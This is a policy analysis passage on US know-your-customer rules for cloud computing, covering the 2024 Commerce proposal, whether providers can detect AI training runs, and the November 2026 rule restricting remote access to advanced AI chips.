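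They did not trust the exemption as drafted. CCIA noted that Commerce had set no deadline for decisions and offered no appeal if it revoked an exemption. A company might therefore have to build the identity programme anyway, in case it lost the exemption. Voci wanted companies to have at least two years to build the programme after Commerce decided on their application. BSA proposed automatic exemptions for companies that meet recognised security standards. Outside industry, the Institute for Security and Technology also saw potential in the exemption in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), provided Commerce specified the minimum elements of a programme and gave companies due process before revoking approval.

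The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also proposed a fallback that would have defeated the purpose of the checks. It would have exempted products aimed at individuals and small businesses, including many of the cheap servers that hackers rent. For other products, a provider could treat customers as American if they signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address or certified that they were American. A hacker who already controlled an American server could use its address to sign up for another.

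Voci suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting close allies. This would spare many honest customers the checks, but it would also spare a Russian hacker using a stolen German identity.

### Competitors and allies

Foreign cloud companies would not have had to follow the rule unless they resold American services. BSA warned that customers would go elsewhere if they had to wait for verification, and asked Commerce to let them use their accounts in the meantime. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected business customers to object most, since they would have to disclose their owners and keep that information current. Voci pointed to European governments that were already promoting their own cloud providers, and to Chinese companies selling below cost in emerging markets.

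BSA and the coalition predicted losses without estimating their size. American companies were starting from a strong position, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about two-thirds of a $180 billion market, according to Allison and Triolo. Heim and Egan thought that data-protection laws and the speed advantage of nearby data centres would at first slow any loss of customers, but that customers might eventually leave. They also thought American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners.

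Allied governments also had reasons to object. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts had told President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. They suggested that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. BSA proposed much the same arrangement, which shows that at least part of the industry objected more to supplying the information than to the government receiving it.

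### Reporting customers to the government

The report on AI training faced a legal problem that the identity checks did not. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. BSA explained that the process depends on the type of record:

- a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment
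- a court order for other records about the customer's activity
- a warrant for the content of communications.

The proposal would have required providers to send Commerce several of these details routinely, without any such process. The law's emergency exception applies only where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. CDT argued that the general emergency-powers act behind the proposal could not override such a specific statute. It pointed out that the government could already use subpoenas or national security letters (demands for records in terrorism and espionage cases). These tools help only when investigators already have a case, whereas Commerce wanted to learn about training runs it had no reason to suspect.

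BSA proposed a more practical solution, in which the foreign customer would report directly to the government and the provider would only check that the customer had done so. This would largely avoid the conflict, because the statute restricts what the provider discloses.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised two further legal objections. The first was that the emergency-powers act covers dealings with foreigners, while the identity checks would in practice reach Americans dealing with American companies. Commerce could have answered that it could not regulate dealings with foreigners without first establishing who is foreign. The second objection, which was harder to answer, concerned Commerce's planned notices on which AI models the reporting requirement covered. Commerce described these notices as mere interpretation, which does not require public comment. But the notices would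 determine who had to report, and the coalition argued that courts treat such rules as new law.

### Can a provider recognise a training run?

The coalition told Commerce that providers have "no way of knowing" when customers are training an AI model. It asked that they be able to rely on each customer's own certification. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, published a month before the comment deadline, reached a more optimistic conclusion after examining what providers record and interviewing six of them. The main kinds of information are:

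| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records (type and number of chips, hours of use) | Yes | The most computing a customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Data on the whole cluster (power use, traffic between machines) | Yes | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Data on each machine (how busy its chips and memory are) | Some do | A closer estimate of the amount and type of work | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
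| The customer's code and data | No | What the model is and what it learns from | Providers normally cannot look |

The largest training runs should be easy to detect. Heim and Egan calculated that reaching 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $350 million at cloud prices. Customers who needed more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

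Training also differs from running a finished model for users. During training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data in regular patterns, while little traffic leaves the cluster. A finished model sends a steady flow of answers to many internet addresses, though activity may fall at night when users are asleep.

It was less certain that providers could classify computing jobs automatically. Software that researchers had trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so classifying jobs in commercial data centres would be harder. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high. If a provider had 200 large customers and one was training a reportable model, a 5 percent rate of false alarms would wrongly flag about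 ten of the others.

Heim and colleagues wanted each provider to track how fast a customer was computing, as well as the total computation used, to catch customers who split a training run among providers. A developer who trains for a month with one company and then moves to another may stay below the threshold for total computation at each, but the speed would still be suspicious.

The coalition was therefore wrong about large training runs but right about the test Commerce had drafted. A provider cannot tell from chip-hours whether a model could help hackers, and CDT noted that the draft's references to disinformation and to tricking people could cover almost any system that generates text. BSA asked Commerce to use a compute threshold instead, suggesting 10^26 operations. It accepted that this threshold would include some customers who were using the chips for something else and would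 miss powerful smaller models.

Certifications and technical checks can work together. In the procedure that Heim and colleagues outlined, a large customer declares what it is doing, the provider compares the declaration with its own data, and staff follow up if the two do not match. The broadcasting rule that the coalition cited as legal precedent supports a similar approach. It lets distributors rely on programme makers' certifications unless the distributor knew or should have known that a certification was false.

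### A narrow check or a broad one

People who wanted more oversight of AI still had reasons to dislike the rule. Heim and colleagues noted complaints about checking every foreign customer and limited their argument to customers using enough compute for the most advanced models. Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen developers trained at that scale. Even at $4,500 each, the highest price in the coalition's bank survey, checking 12 customers would cost $54,000, whereas checking a million at Commerce's figure of $39 each would cost $39 million.

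Some researchers also found the AI provisions too limited. Heim and Egan had urged Commerce to cover models that posed dangers other than hacking, which the proposal did not do. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computing power each region was renting, because a sudden rise in small orders from China could mean that developers were splitting up their work. To detect this without exposing client lists, they suggested a cryptographic method that would show two providers only the customers they shared. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the government would have no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run merely because the model might be misused later.

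A compute threshold would not address the problem behind Trump's 2021 order, since a hacker may need only one cheap server. BSA, the Chamber of Commerce and the other associations behind the CCIA letter asked Commerce to split the rule in two, which would have let it design an AI rule closer to the one the researchers wanted. But the associations suggested limiting AI reports to customers from countries of concern, while Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on American developers as well.

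## From customer checks to export licences, 2024 to 2026

Commerce has not finalized the 2024 proposal, which has since lost part of its legal basis. The requirement to report AI training relied on Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The identity checks relied on Trump's 2021 order, which is still in force and is listed in the March 2026 notice extending the national emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity-check requirement, but it would probably need a new presidential order to require the AI reports under the same emergency law.

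The 2021 order was about hackers who rent cheap servers, but by 2026 the government's main worry about the cloud had become Chinese companies that rent expensive chips because they are not allowed to buy them.

### Renting chips that China could not buy

In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing Chinese tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The US did not allow either chip to be exported to China. The university bought access through a Chinese intermediary. Reuters found at least ten other Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services.

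The $28,000 was a small sum, enough to rent eight H100s for a month at about $5 per chip-hour, the price implied by Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate. The 2024 proposal would have required the intermediary, as a foreign reseller, to identify the university, but it would not have required anyone to report AI training at that scale.

The purchase was also legal, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014. A company needed a licence to ship an H100 to Shenzhen, but not to let someone in Shenzhen use an H100 in another country.

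Congress has considered changing this by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote access as it controls the shipment of goods. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, which then went to the Senate. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would instead let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse. This permission matters because federal privacy law restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers, as BSA and CDT pointed out in 2024.

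California came close to adopting a scheme closer to Egan and Heim's original. Its AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and business purpose of any customer who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The threshold was high, and the requirement would have applied to Americans and foreigners alike. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

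### A worldwide licence that never took effect

The Biden administration made its last attempt to control where AI chips go on 15 January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau announced in May 2025, under Trump, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The government withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026, so for a year and a half companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

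Customer checks returned in January 2026, when Commerce set out the terms on which it would license exports of some AI chips to Chinese buyers. The recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau are also limited to half the volume shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the US. The KYC condition relies on the Chinese recipient to do the checking, and that recipient may have little reason to turn away the customers Washington worries about.

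### How the November 2026 rule works

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a much broader measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect three days later as an "interim final rule", which binds companies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual round of comments beforehand. The 2024 proposal, which rested on emergency powers, had gone through two rounds of comments without producing a rule.

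The new rule controls the supply of chips, without declaring that renting one out is an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

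Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The seller needs a licence before it ships, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Beijing. If the operator instead buys the chips to serve Malaysian banks and signs up the subsidiary a year later, the operator itself needs a licence, because the use of the chips has changed. That holds even if it bought them second-hand. The requirement also covers chips inside a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

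A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such customers when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". These could limit its supply of new chips, and that threat is probably the strongest leverage the US has over a foreign company whose chips have already arrived.

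The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users. The exemption could be hard to police because recommender systems are themselves AI models that companies train on large numbers of chips, and a provider normally cannot look at a customer's code to see which kind of model the customer is building.

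#### Five countries and the American exception

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them there. Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, but it would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from there.

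Commerce also threatened to penalize governments that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the export-control system. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Without that reach, the new rule would have little effect on chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia.

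#### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. One phrase suggests otherwise, because the licence requirement covers data centres "wherever located". But a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia goes through none of these. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centres in "third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

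As a result, a Chinese AI company could need a licensed supplier to rent 1,000 chips in Johor but not in Virginia, unless it is on a sanctions list or some other restriction applies. One argument for this gap is that the US can monitor and cut off a data centre on its own soil much more easily than one in Malaysia. But that monitoring was meant to come from the 2024 proposal, which would have required the American provider to identify the customer. The Remote Access Security Act could also close the gap, because its controls would apply to access whether or not a chip crossed a border.

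### How much computing power the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives roughly 15,800. Then:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent utilisation, the time these chips would need to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order is:

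10^26 ÷ (760 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

The cluster in Biden's test for foreign customers was about 130 times as large as the new threshold, which is still well above the needs of a university department. Renting the 760 H100s needed to reach the threshold would cost about $33 million a year at $5 per chip-hour. Because newer chips are more powerful, about 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

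A customer can train a capable model with computing power just below the licence threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A customer with 750 H100s could accumulate that many chip-hours in about five months. The threshold would therefore slow a developer repeating that run without a licence, but not prevent the run. It is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models of 2026, which need far more computing power.

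The obvious way around such a limit is to split an order. The rule adds together "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as a single whole, but does not appear to add together unconnected ones. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work quite well for running a finished model, since each site could answer its own share of users' requests.

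Conversely, a data centre might cross the limit by serving many small customers, if their computing power is added together. The rule's introduction describes the limit as computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which leaves unclear whether ten Chinese customers with 100 chips each count separately or together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how customers' computing power should be counted, and to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

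### Early reactions

Support came quickly from Congress. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement goes further than the rule, which allows sales and rentals under licence.

The timing drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. According to Johnson, it had reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. These are suspicions, and the rule does not name the company. But the two allegations call for different remedies. The new rule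 is meant to close the gap that would have let Megaspeed rent out chips in South-East Asia, whereas sending chips to China without a licence was already against the rules, so preventing it would require better enforcement.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, similarly objected that Commerce had not published its evidence against each of the five countries, or shown how much of the problem new licences would solve that better enforcement of the old ones would not. It was an early response, but the complaint is fair, and it resembles the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's 2024 complaint about the missing figures on hacking.

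In its announcement, the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licences.

Lawyers have focused on earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster call some of the claims in the rule about the legal status of those projects "contestable". Operators could cite the bureau's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, so any attempt to treat the projects as violations would probably end in court.

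### Compared with the 2024 proposal

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers it is aimed at | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Who checks them | American providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators of any nationality |
| Location of the computers | Anywhere, if the provider is American | Outside the US |
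| Scale | No minimum for identity checks; about 100,000 H100s for an AI report under Biden's temporary test | About 760 H100s |
| Result | The provider keeps records, and reports very large training runs to Commerce | The supplier or operator needs a licence |

The new rule avoids several of the objections that held back the old one. It does not require anyone to check the passport of a person renting a $10 server, and few customers use 760 AI chips. It also weakens the argument that customers would move to foreign clouds, because a Malaysian or Emirati provider with American chips must follow the same rule. Customers could still move to providers that use Chinese chips, as Egan and Heim feared they would under a blanket ban.

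The new rule still requires companies to establish who their customers are. Under Bureau of Industry and Security requirements, exporters, chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. These checks are a form of KYC, and a Chinese company can try to evade them with a shell company, just as critics had expected hackers to do. The 2024 proposal would have required a provider to identify a customer's beneficial owners, whereas the need for a licence under the new rule depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore start-up with a 30 percent owner in Shanghai would have had to name that person under the 2024 proposal, but may not need a licensed supplier now if nobody in China controls it.

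A licence requirement also lets the government refuse permission in advance or attach conditions. The 2024 report would not have allowed this, because it could have reached Commerce after the training had begun, and the customer would not have had to wait for permission. But the government will learn nothing from this rule about a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates, however large the model, unless the developer has a parent company in one of the listed countries.

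The rule also does nothing about hackers. The SolarWinds attackers needed just an ordinary server at an American hosting company, with no AI chips. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a former White House technology official, has renewed the case for KYC in the cloud. Trump's 2021 order still directs Commerce to write the rules.
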